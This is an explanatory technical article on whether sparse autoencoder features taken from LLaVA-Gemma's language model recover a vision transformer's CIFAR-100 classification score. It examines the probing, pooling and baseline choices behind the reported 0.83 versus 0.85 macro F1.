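# Recovering a vision transformer's classification performance from sparse features

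## What is being compared when sparse features are set against a vision model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because a feature is often easier to describe in words than a neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things. The rewriting loses some information, and image classification is one way to measure how much. A researcher compares a vision model's score on a set of labelled pictures with the score obtained from sparse features. In a 2024 experiment, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues reported 0.85 for a vision transformer and 0.83 for features taken from a language model that received the images through that transformer. The meaning of such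 a comparison depends on where in the system the features came from and how they were turned into a predicted class.

### One image through a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) applies the architecture used in language models to images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a version that cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 336 by 336 image with 14-pixel patches gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each of these patches has 14 × 14 pixels in three colour channels, or 588 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed width (1,024 numbers in the "Large" model). The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's location in the image, to produce a token.

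The model places one extra token, the class token (often written CLS), in front of the patch tokens. This token starts out the same for every image. All 577 tokens pass through a stack of layers, 24 in the Large size. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector. By the last layer, the class token contains information from the patches, and its final state serves as the summary of the image. A classification head, in the simplest case one linear layer, turns that summary into a score for each class.

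A head trained for one set of classes can't classify images into another. To test their models on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes such as dolphin and skyscraper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the old head with a new one and continued training the whole network. Their largest model then reached 94.55% accuracy. Training only the new head, with the rest of the network frozen, would probably give lower accuracy. The vision transformer's performance therefore depends on which head is used and how much of the rest of the network is retrained, so 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing both.

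### CLIP, a classifier written in text

CLIP uses text in place of a fixed classification head. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. When the image encoder is a vision transformer, a linear projection maps its summary of the image into the space shared with the text embeddings.

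Zero-shot classification follows directly. The text encoder embeds one description per class, for instance "A photo of a dolphin", and the prediction is the class whose description lies closest to the image:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \ \cos(v, t_c)$$

where $v$ is the image embedding and $t_c$ the embedding of class $c$'s description. Nobody has to supply labelled pictures. As Radford and colleagues note, this is still a linear classifier, one whose weights the text encoder generates. The wording therefore affects the score: on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the "A photo of a" template added 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5.

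A linear classifier can also be trained on the same image features using labels. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 points below this classifier, and it came within three points on only five. CLIP therefore has at least two baseline scores on any dataset, and how good sparse features look can depend on which one they are compared with.

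### From patches to language-model tokens

A LLaVA-type model uses a vision transformer as the front end of a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP's ViT-L/14 (the Large size with 14-pixel patches) and kept the grid of patch outputs, $Z_v$, instead of the summary. A connector, in this first LLaVA a single matrix, converts each patch vector to the width of the language model's word embeddings:

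$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The language model receives these vectors as input tokens alongside the user's question and generates text. The vision transformer's weights stay fixed. Liu and colleagues first trained the connector alone on 595,000 image–caption pairs, then trained the connector and the language model together on examples of instructions and answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) credits that second stage, more than architectural complexity, with most of the model's ability with images. The model's successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP and a small multi-layer network as connector, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). The 576 image patches become 576 language-model tokens.

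The language model therefore receives patch outputs instead of the summary that CLIP's own classifier uses, and the patch outputs may come from an earlier layer. On a set of science questions, Liu and colleagues found that patch outputs from before the last layer gave 90.92% accuracy, compared with 89.96% for those from the last layer. They suspected that the last layer mainly captures global properties of the picture and captures less local detail.

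### The sparse autoencoder

Take the vector of d numbers that one token has at one layer of a model, and call this dense activation $x$. An SAE encodes it as a vector $z$ of n features, with n much larger than d, and then rebuilds it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function that sets many entries to zero, $b$ is an offset common to all inputs, and $b_{enc}$ shifts the point at which each feature switches on. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one feature adds, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus a weighted sum of a few directions. Chen and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 features for activations 2,048 wide. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used up to 49,152 features for activations 768 wide in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for vision models.

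Training adjusts the SAE to minimise the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over a large stock of activations while the original model stays frozen. The SAE also needs a way to keep most of its many features at zero. One method uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to the loss. Another, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues for TopK because it directly sets L0, the number of features active at once, whereas the penalty also shrinks every active value towards zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) used the TopK idea before it was applied to interpretability. It proposed feeding the sparse codes to a classifier, and reported slightly better results when the classifier received somewhat more active features than training had allowed.

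None of this training needs labels, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two usual ways to describe a feature after training, which are to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or to intervene on the model along the feature's direction and observe the effect.

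As a toy example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the SAE has four features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which people who inspected the images named fur, water, metal and sand. Suppose also that $b$ is zero, every entry of $b_{enc}$ is −0.6, and the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, adds $b_{enc}$ and applies a ReLU. A photograph of an otter gives x = (3, 1). The dot products are 3, 1, −3 and −1, so the features are z = (2.4, 0.4, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (2.4, 0.4), with a squared error of 0.72. A photograph of a cat gives x = (3, 0.2), so z = (2.4, 0, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2.4, 0), with a squared error of 0.40. L0 averages 1.5 over the two pictures. The codes are easy to read, since the otter has fur and some water and the cat has only fur, but both reconstructions are too weak and the cat's small water component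 is lost.

### Reading labels from the features, or running the model on them

There are two ways to get a classification score out of such features, and they answer different questions.

A trained probe tests whether the labels can be predicted from the features. The researcher trains a new classifier, usually linear, on the features of labelled images and scores it on images not used in training. In the toy case, a probe might learn the rule "otter if water exceeds 0.2", which is right for both pictures.

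Substitution tests whether the original model still works on the reconstruction. At some layer, $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, and the remaining layers and the head run as before. Joseph and colleagues did this layer by layer in CLIP and in DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, and recorded the loss with the original activations, with the reconstruction, and with the activations set to zero. Suppose the toy model's own head outputs "otter" when the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. It classifies both examples correctly from the dense activations, but the otter's second coordinate is 0.4 in the reconstruction, so the head outputs "cat". The probe still classifies both correctly from the same features because its threshold was fitted to the shrunken values, while the original head's threshold stays at 0.5.

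A probe can also use information that the model's own classifier does not use. Even without an SAE, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 10 to 25 points lower than its accuracy with a trained classifier, and this gap measures that unused information. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found that a linear classifier was more accurate on ImageNet with CLIP's sparse features (81.85%) than with its dense embeddings (79.67%). The SAE computes its features from the embedding alone, so they cannot contain information about the image that the embedding lacks. The sparse features must therefore be easier for a linear classifier to learn from. Olson and colleagues suspect that training the SAE on ImageNet beforehand helped, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have raised the dense baseline.

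Can substitution succeed where a probe fails? At the last layer, with a linear head, it should not in principle. If the head computes a class score $w \cdot \hat{x}$, then

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = (W_{dec}^{\top} w) \cdot z + w \cdot b$$

which is itself a linear function of the features, so some linear probe gives the same answers. Finding that probe from labels is another matter: 100 classes and 16,384 features mean over 1.6 million weights. At earlier layers even the guarantee disappears, because the rest of the model is non-linear and can extract from the reconstruction what no linear probe can.

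Pooling puts the probe at a further disadvantage. An SAE that runs on every token produces 576 feature vectors per image, but an image classifier needs one. Chen and colleagues either summed each feature over the tokens or kept only the N highest activations, and they also tried binarising, which records only whether a feature is active. Summing discards position, so fur on the left and water on the right gives the same total as the reverse. Substitution keeps position because each reconstruction goes back to its own token. Summing can also undo the sparsity. With 64 active features per token, 576 tokens allow 36,864 activations, more than twice the number of features in the SAE that Chen and colleagues used, so the pooled vector may not be sparse.

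### Features from the vision transformer and from further along

What the dense score is a baseline for depends on where the sparse features come from. For classification, Olson and colleagues trained their SAEs on the vision encoders' final image embeddings. The sparse and dense classifiers therefore start from the same vector, and if they are trained equally, a difference in score reflects the conversion of that vector into sparse features. Joseph and colleagues also took features from within the vision transformer, using separate SAEs for class tokens and patches.

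Other researchers take the features from the language model of a LLaVA-type system. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025) trained an SAE at one layer of LLaVA-NeXT, with everything else frozen. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) started from SAEs made for a text-only model and adapted them to the multimodal one. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* kept the text SAE fixed and trained the connector so that the SAE's existing features would apply to image tokens. Chen and colleagues applied an SAE trained on Google's small language model Gemma to image tokens inside LLaVA-Gemma, without adapting the SAE or the connector. Hinck, Olson and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLaVA-Gemma* how they built that system by attaching a vision encoder to Gemma and then fine-tuning the connector and Gemma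 together.

By that point the image has passed through a connector and several language-model layers, any of which may discard information or rearrange it into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. An SAE at that point does not receive the vision transformer's activations, so a score close to the vision transformer's is not evidence that the SAE reconstructs them.

The SAE may not reconstruct the language model's activations well either. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, unlike other models, SAEs trained on the base version did not transfer to the chat version. LLaVA-Gemma was built from the chat version, but Chen and colleagues used an SAE trained on the base version. Their 0.83 comes from a trained probe, and they report no substitution score, so the SAE could well reconstruct this model's activations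 poorly despite the high probe score. However, the transfer test used text in the chat model, and image tokens might behave differently.

### Accuracy, macro F1 and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right. Macro F1, the measure behind 0.83 and 0.85, works class by class. For class c, precision $P_c$ is the share of the images assigned to c that belong there, and recall $R_c$ is the share of the images in c that the classifier finds. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score for that class, and macro F1 averages it over all C classes:

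$$F_c = \frac{2 P_c R_c}{P_c + R_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F_c$$

Accuracy and macro F1 diverge most when classes differ in size. Given 90 cats and 10 otters, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has an accuracy of 0.90, but its F1 is 0.95 for cats and zero for otters, so its macro F1 is 0.47. CIFAR-100 has equally many images in each class, which usually keeps the two figures close. Even then, dividing a macro F1 by an accuracy gives a ratio with no clear meaning, because they measure different things.

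Neither measure shows how a classifier reached its answers, so neither directly measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes and uses to reach its output. Substitution gives more direct evidence about faithfulness than a probe does, because the model's own later layers have to work with the reconstruction, whereas a probe learns its own rule. For example, if every otter in the training pictures happened to lie on sand, a probe could use the sand feature to distinguish otters from cats and score perfectly, even if the original model relied on water.

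## How did features from LLaVA come within two points of its vision transformer?

In *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues asked whether features that an SAE had learned from text would still be meaningful when the language model was processing a picture. They posted the work on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to treat it as work in progress. The features scored 0.83 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.85 for the vision transformer, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the features "recover nearly 100% of the ViT performance".

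### From a photograph to one row of numbers

The system was llava-gemma-2b, Intel's published version of LLaVA-Gemma. Each CIFAR-100 picture is enlarged from 32 pixels square to 336 and split into 576 patches, one per image token, so each patch covers about 1.3 of the original pixels in each direction. A single patch contains almost nothing that can identify a dolphin, so the vision transformer has to move information between tokens to recognize one.

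Chen and colleagues took their SAEs from a public set made for Gemma's residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. These SAEs had never processed an image token. For one picture at one layer, they output a table of 576 rows and 16,384 columns in which most entries are zero.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, later wrote out the rules for pooling these rows into one. Let $f_t$ be the features of token t. Plain summing adds them up:

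$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{576} f_t$$

Top-N pooling first sets all but the N largest features of each token to zero and then sums what remains. Binarising comes last and replaces each total with a one or a zero:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_i > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the toy SAE for fur, water, metal and sand receives an otter picture with only three tokens, whose features are (2.4, 0, 0, 0), (1.9, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0, 0.2). Summing them gives (4.3, 1.2, 0, 0.2), and binarising the sum gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which describes a furry animal near water. With N = 1, each token keeps only its largest feature, so the sum is (4.3, 0.9, 0, 0) and the binary version is (1, 0, 0, 0), the same row a cat on a carpet would get. Dropping weak features can therefore remove the feature that separates two classes, especially when it is spread weakly over many tokens.

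The threshold of 1 applies to a feature's total across all tokens, so the average needed to pass it depends on the number of tokens. Over 576 tokens, a feature that averages only 0.002 per token passes, and so does one that reaches 1.2 on a single patch and is zero elsewhere. In a 20-token sentence, a feature would need to average more than 0.05 per token. In 2024, Chen and colleagues described binarising only as capping the values to show whether a feature is active, so they may have used a different cut-off from the later paper's.

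The linear classifier that follows is the only part of the procedure that learns anything about CIFAR-100.

### What the features appeared to detect

Before classifying anything, Chen and colleagues checked which features occurred in each of 10,000 pictures, 100 from each of the 100 classes. A feature specific to one class should occur in about 100 of these pictures, so they discarded every feature that occurred in more than 1,000 as too general. For each class, they then listed the two features that occurred in the most pictures of that class, with machine-written descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. The table gives the most frequent feature for four classes at three layers, with the number of pictures out of 100 in which it occurred.

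| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscraper | Real estate listings and office spaces (11) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Boy | Sports teams and community organisations (17) | Cultural or traditional clothing (87) | Clothing and apparel products (89) |
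| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Aerial activities and operations (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

Near the start of the language model, the feature descriptions have little to do with the pictures. For example, the feature for sports teams and community organisations was among the top two for skyscrapers, boys and clouds. By layer 10, most of the descriptions fit, and the features occur in most pictures of the class. This is fair evidence that some directions learned from text also respond to matching visual content, in a model whose training had pushed image tokens towards concepts the language model already represented.

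Clouds are an exception. At layer 12, their second most frequent feature, present in 89 of the 100 pictures, has the description "Terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure". The feature probably responds to the word "cloud", which appeared mostly in technical contexts in the texts used to produce the description, and pictures of clouds probably have representations close to that word's. An SAE trained on the chat version of Gemma supports this reading, since its most frequent feature for the same class, present in 80 pictures, has the description "The word 'cloud' in various contexts". The cloud-computing description is wrong for the photographs, but the classifier doesn't use descriptions. The feature can still help it if the feature's value tends to be higher for clouds than for other classes, which may well be the case.

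The counts show how many pictures in a class contain a feature but not how many pictures outside it do, and classification depends on both. The cut-off lets a feature occur in up to 1,000 pictures, so as many as 911 of those containing the cloud-computing feature could show something else. The clothing feature found in 89 of the pictures of boys presumably also fires on many of the girls, men and women in CIFAR-100. With the chat model's SAE, a feature for the sun occurs in 57 skyscraper pictures and 47 cloud pictures, which suggests that it picks up bright sky. Telling the classes apart must depend on combinations of such features, which a list of the top two per class doesn't show.

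In all four classes, the top feature from the base model's SAE at layer 12 occurred in more pictures than the top feature from the chat model's SAE: 77 against 60 for dolphins, 87 against 78 for skyscrapers, 89 against 88 for boys and 92 against 80 for clouds. This was so even though LLaVA-Gemma was built from the chat version of Gemma, which SAEs made for that version might be expected to suit better. The evidence is weak, because an SAE that activates more features per token would have higher counts for that reason alone, but the base SAE was at least not obviously useless on image tokens.

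### The scores

Chen and colleagues give a further baseline of 0.75 for a ResNet, an older kind of image network that uses convolutions instead of attention. They also trained a linear probe on the end-of-image token, which marks where the picture ends in the language model's input, and it scored 0.48.

The features did best at layer 10. Layer 6 did moderately well but needed more features per token, and layer 17, near the end of the language model, did worse. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to late layers specialising in the model's own task. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because the last layers have to produce the next word. In the later experiments on text, Gallifant and colleagues also found that middle layers usually scored slightly higher than early or late ones.

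Binarised features from layer 6 classified reliably even with little training data. Yet the layer's most frequent feature for dolphins is described as being about a book called *The Blue Zones*, and its most frequent feature for skyscrapers as being about magnification and inspection. A set of features can evidently support a good classifier before the descriptions of the most common ones make sense. It remains open whether features with no meaning at all would score nearly as well.

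Summing all features, or keeping the top 50 per token, worked better than keeping 10, 5 or 3, and scores fell noticeably when fewer than 10 were kept. Binarising also helped, most of all when each token kept only three or five features. Its benefit was less consistent in the later text experiments, where binarising the full sum worked about as well as the best top-N setting, but binarising after top-N pooling sometimes lowered the score. Gallifant and colleagues chose the binarised full sum as their default because it avoids ranking features on every token. They describe binarising as feature selection that removes weak activations, though over 576 tokens a threshold of 1 removes only very weak ones. On images, it may mainly stop a few features with very large totals from dominating the classifier.

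Chen and colleagues also varied the share of pictures used for training from 10% to 50%, and tested on the rest. If they split the same 10,000 pictures they used for the feature lists, the classifier had between 10 and 50 training pictures per class. Binarised features from layers 6 and 10 still performed well with the least training data, while those from layer 17 did worse and improved as data grew. A classifier with 16,384 weights per class can easily memorise ten examples per class, so good scores on unseen pictures mean that the pooled features already group the classes fairly well.

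In an unfinished run on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, reported in a footnote, features from layer 6 reached a macro F1 of 0.49. That is far below the nearly 80% accuracy that Olson and colleagues got from CLIP's dense embeddings, so the gap to the vision transformer may grow when there are more classes and finer distinctions. But the two results use different measures and protocols, and layer 6 was not the best layer on CIFAR-100. There is also no ImageNet score for LLaVA-Gemma's vision transformer for comparison.

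### How the vision transformer got 0.85

Chen and colleagues describe the 0.85 as the score of the same ViT used in the model, but they don't explain how they turned it into a CIFAR-100 classifier. At least three procedures would fit their description, and the two-point gap would mean something different under each.

The 0.85 baseline may come from a linear classifier trained on the vision transformer's frozen output, with the same pictures and the same split as for the features. That would be the fairest comparison, and a score of 0.83 would then mean that the labels are almost as easy to read from pooled features in the middle of the language model as from the vision transformer itself. The baseline may instead be CLIP's zero-shot classification, the weaker of CLIP's two baselines, which would favour the SAE features because they had labelled pictures to learn from. Or it may come from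 a vision transformer that was retrained in full on CIFAR-100, either for this paper or by someone else. The baseline would then have an advantage that the features lacked, and 0.83 would be more impressive than it looks.

The training data could also differ. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images and 100 test images per class. A vision-transformer baseline trained on the standard set would have had at least ten times as many labelled images as a feature classifier limited to 50 per class. Gallifant and colleagues later released their code for data loading, activation extraction and pooling in a public repository, MOSAIC, but their paper does not describe a protocol for the 2024 baseline either.

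Sampling error is a smaller worry, because with 5,000 test pictures a score near 0.83 has a standard error of about half a point, and chance alone would rarely produce a two-point gap. Rounding matters about as much, since the true gap could be anywhere from one to three points. The 0.83 presumably comes from layer 10 with summed or top-50 features, the settings that scored best. If Chen and colleagues chose that combination by its score on the test pictures, the figure is slightly too high. None of this would turn a near-match into a large gap, but a change in how the vision transformer was classified could.

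Even with a documented protocol, a two-point gap would be the net effect of the connector, roughly the first ten layers of Gemma, the SAE and the pooling. The connector and the Gemma layers could have lost information or made it easier to read.

### One token against 576

The 0.48 looks at first like evidence for the SAE. A probe on the language model's own activations gets fewer than half the classes right, and the SAE's features get most of them. But the probe reads one token, while the features come from all 576. (Chen and colleagues do not specify what the end-of-image probe took as input; dense activations are the natural reading.)

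| | End-of-image token only | All image tokens, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Dense activations | 0.48 | No score |
| SAE features | No score | 0.83 |

Going from 0.48 to 0.83 means changing both the representation and the number of tokens, and separating their effects would require results for the two empty cells. The number of tokens could easily account for most of the difference. If every token carried a weak signal about the class together with independent noise, averaging 576 of them would reduce the noise by a factor of 24, the square root of 576. Neighbouring patches of an enlarged 32-pixel picture have much in common, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still be large. The model also has no particular reason to collect a summary of the picture in the end-of-image token, because the question usually comes afterwards, and the question and answer tokens can attend to the image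 tokens directly.

The missing control is cheap. It would average the dense activations over the same tokens at the same layer,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{576}\sum_{t=1}^{576} x_t$$

and train the same linear classifier on the 2,048 numbers of $\bar{x}$. A score near 0.83 would mean that the language model's activations held the class in readable form all along and that the SAE neither added to it nor lost much. A clearly higher score would mean that the conversion into text-trained features had cost something, which the comparison with the vision transformer hides. If pooled dense activations scored 0.70, say, the SAE would have made the classes easier to separate.

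Even if the features beat a dense average, that would not be enough to show that the learned directions matter. The SAE applies its ReLU before the pooling, so each token becomes many one-sided features before they are added up, which preserves information that plain averaging cancels. In the toy SAE, the directions for fur and metal are exact opposites, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A picture with one token at (3, 0) and another at (−3, 0) has a dense average of zero, the same as a blank picture. Its features are 2.4 for fur on one token and 2.4 for metal on the other, and their sum records both. Binarising adds another non-linear step, and the classifier also receives eight times as many inputs. Features with random directions would bring some of the same benefits.

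Chen and colleagues also did not intervene on these features to test whether the language model uses them, so their evidence consists of descriptions and a probe score. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* gives an example of such a test on a similar model, LLaVA-NeXT. Asked to make up a story about an image, the unmodified model set it in a cosy living room. When the researchers held a feature for canoes and kayaks at a high value, the model wrote about paddling on calm water instead.

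### The follow-up with PaliGemma 2

Gallifant and colleagues tested images again in their 2025 paper, which is mostly about text. They replaced LLaVA-Gemma with PaliGemma 2, a Google vision-language model built on the newer Gemma 2, and used SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2 models. These SAEs, too, were trained only on text. The test datasets were CIFAR-100, Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower), and a set covering 20 Indian dishes. The flowers and dishes are a harder test of text-trained features in one respect, since telling similar flowers apart depends on visual details that people seldom put into words.

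The full sum with binarising worked best overall, as it had on text. Gallifant and colleagues give the individual scores in a chart but draw no more detailed conclusions from them. They call this work preliminary and say a fuller multimodal study is needed. Their abstract says the features generalise to visual classification in a "zero-shot manner". The SAE was not trained on images, but the logistic regression on top of it was trained on labelled ones, so this is not zero-shot classification in CLIP's sense.

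In 2024, Chen and colleagues described the features as coming from the 576 image tokens, whereas Gallifant and colleagues fed PaliGemma 2 pairs of images and text and refer to "partial textual inputs". If Gallifant and colleagues also summed over the prompt's tokens, the effect depends on whether those tokens can attend to the image. If they cannot, they would add the same amounts to the feature totals for every image, which a linear classifier can ignore. If they can, they would carry information about the image that the language model has already turned into something closer to words, and a text-trained SAE may handle that better than it handles image tokens.

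Neither the conference paper nor the preprint repeats the comparison with a vision transformer in its account of the image experiments. The appendix reprints the lists of features retrieved for LLaVA-Gemma, including cloud computing, but not the scores of 0.83 and 0.85. PaliGemma 2 has a different vision encoder from LLaVA-Gemma, so the earlier 0.85 can't serve as its baseline. The claim of near-complete recovery therefore rests on the single comparison in the 2024 post.

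The paper's text experiments, unlike its image experiments, compare SAE features with dense activations from the same layer. The task was to detect toxic messages in five languages with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each cell below gives the macro F1 for SAE features, then for dense activations. "Translated" means that the test messages had been translated into English.

| Model and test messages | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
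|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original | 0.759 / 0.772 | 0.794 / 0.792 | 0.766 / 0.765 |
| Base, translated | 0.763 / 0.771 | 0.798 / 0.794 | 0.771 / 0.766 |
| Chat, original | 0.754 / 0.755 | 0.784 / 0.770 | 0.751 / 0.755 |
| Chat, translated | 0.761 / 0.761 | 0.778 / 0.776 | 0.753 / 0.747 |

At layer 20 of the base model, the features score 0.002 higher. Across all twelve pairs, they score higher in seven, lower in four and the same in one, and both columns average 0.769. Gallifant and colleagues report a wider margin when they vary the amount of training data (0.85 to 0.90 for binarised features against 0.80 to 0.85 for dense activations), so the size of the advantage depends on the set-up. How the features are chosen matters at least as much. At layer 31 of the base model, on the original messages, a classifier using only the ten features that differed most between toxic and harmless training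 messages scored 0.785, 0.019 above the full set.

The dense activations in this table again come from only the last token, while the features come from the whole message. On text, this apparently hurt the dense probe very little, perhaps because the last token has attended to everything before it and the model needs a good summary there to predict what follows. On CIFAR-100, the same mismatch accompanied a 35-point gap. The text task has two classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, so a strict comparison isn't possible, but the contrast is consistent with the low score of 0.48 reflecting a poor choice of token more than a weakness of dense activations.

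## How much of the vision transformer's information reaches the language model?

Chen and colleagues got their best scores from features about ten layers into the language model, after the picture had passed through a vision transformer and a connector. The steps after the vision transformer can make information about what the picture shows easier for a linear classifier to use, though they can't add to it. A probe deep inside a LLaVA-type model can therefore come close to the vision transformer's score or even beat it.

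### Why later layers can help a probe without adding information

Let $Y$ be the class of a picture and $V$ the vision transformer's patch outputs. Their mutual information, $I(Y;V)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $V$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so the uncertainty starts at log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Now let $X$ be the image-token activations at some layer of the language model and $Z$ the SAE features at that layer. If the model computes $X$ from $V$ alone and the SAE computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, the data-processing inequality states that

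$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X) \le I(Y;V)$$

In words, processing can lose information about the class but cannot create it. The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that $V$ and $X$ together hold about $Y$:

$$I(Y;V) + I(Y;X \mid V) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;V \mid X)$$

Because $V$ determines $X$, the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(Y;X)$ cannot exceed $I(Y;V)$. The same steps with $X$ and $Z$ give the other half. The language model's general knowledge makes no difference because its weights, which may encode a great deal about dolphins, are the same for every picture.

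The condition that $X$ depends on $V$ alone usually holds. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) explains that the image normally comes before the question and each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the question can't affect the image tokens. Text placed before the image can affect them. The inequality still holds if that text is the same for every picture, but a prefix that describes the particular picture would be a second source of information.

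A linear probe can become more accurate at a later layer even if that layer adds no information. Suppose a vision transformer outputs two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, for each picture: (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for otters, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for cats. No straight line separates the two classes, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. A later layer can compute $|v_1 + v_2|$ with two ReLU units, which gives 2 for every otter and 0 for every cat. The probe's accuracy then rises from 75% to 100%, although the original two numbers already determined the class.

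Real models show similar gains. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared the connector's output with the image "values", the vectors that attention retrieves from image tokens inside the language model. The connector's output scored 36.9 and the best values scored 46.1 on a task that matches corresponding points on objects in two photographs. The best values also scored higher on the other five tasks, but the comparison favours them because the researchers picked them from every layer and attention head. Segmentation quality (how well the patches belonging to an object are marked) rose until layers 14 and 15, about halfway through the language model, and later dropped steeply. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested causation by disabling attention in parts of the model, and found that the language model could partly make up for vision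 features that lacked context from neighbouring patches.

A probe's score therefore sets only a lower limit on the information in its input. Fano's inequality gives that limit for a classifier with error rate $e$ on $C$ equally common classes:

$$I \ge \log_2 C - h(e) - e \log_2 (C-1)$$

where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. If macro F1 is close to accuracy, a score of 0.83 on CIFAR-100 guarantees about 4.9 bits and 0.85 guarantees about 5.0, but the true amounts could be much higher. A poor score guarantees very little. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) makes this point about its own probes on 14 frozen encoders: where averaged features did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels, the information might still be there in a form that those probes could not read.

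The comparison is even harder if the baseline uses the vision transformer's summary token, because the connector receives the patch outputs instead. Neither determines the other, since the last layer computes both from the previous layer's tokens. The inequality therefore doesn't establish whether the language model's activations or the summary token contain more information about the class. The connector may even receive more of this information than the baseline uses, because it receives 576 patch vectors and the baseline uses one summary vector.

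### What the models answer and what a probe can find

In 2024, multimodal models were far worse at naming objects than their vision encoders were at classifying them, although similar accuracy might be expected if the information survives. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten multimodal models and counted an answer as correct if it contained the class name. They also trained linear classifiers on last-layer activations, averaged over the image tokens and the tokens of a fixed question. The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and its vision encoder, CLIP.

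| | ImageNet | Flowers102 | StanfordCars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1,000 | 102 | 196 | 101 |
| LLaVA, written answer | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA, best-scoring class name | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 85.6 |
| LLaVA, trained probe | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 97.3 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 95.8 |
| CLIP, trained linear layer | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 | 97.6 |

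For the third row, the researchers had the model score every class name and corrected for how likely each name was without the picture. This removes wording errors, such as answering "flower" instead of naming the species, but LLaVA still scores 27 points below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet. The probe does far better than LLaVA does with either way of answering.

The last row is the fairer baseline for the probe, since both use labelled training pictures. Compared with that baseline, the probe on LLaVA's activations scores 8 to 9 points lower on ImageNet and StanfordCars, 2.4 lower on Flowers102 and 0.3 lower on Caltech101, whose classes are broad, like those of CIFAR-100. Since these results did not involve an SAE, the dense activations of a LLaVA-type model might also give a gap of about two points on CIFAR-100. The closeness of 0.83 to 0.85 can therefore be explained without any special property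 of sparse features.

Zhang and colleagues also probed just the last token of the question and reached 76.9% on ImageNet, almost the same as with the average over all tokens. This adds to the evidence that the 0.48 from LLaVA-Gemma's end-of-image token is low because that token was a poor choice, although the two experiments differ in model, layer and training data.

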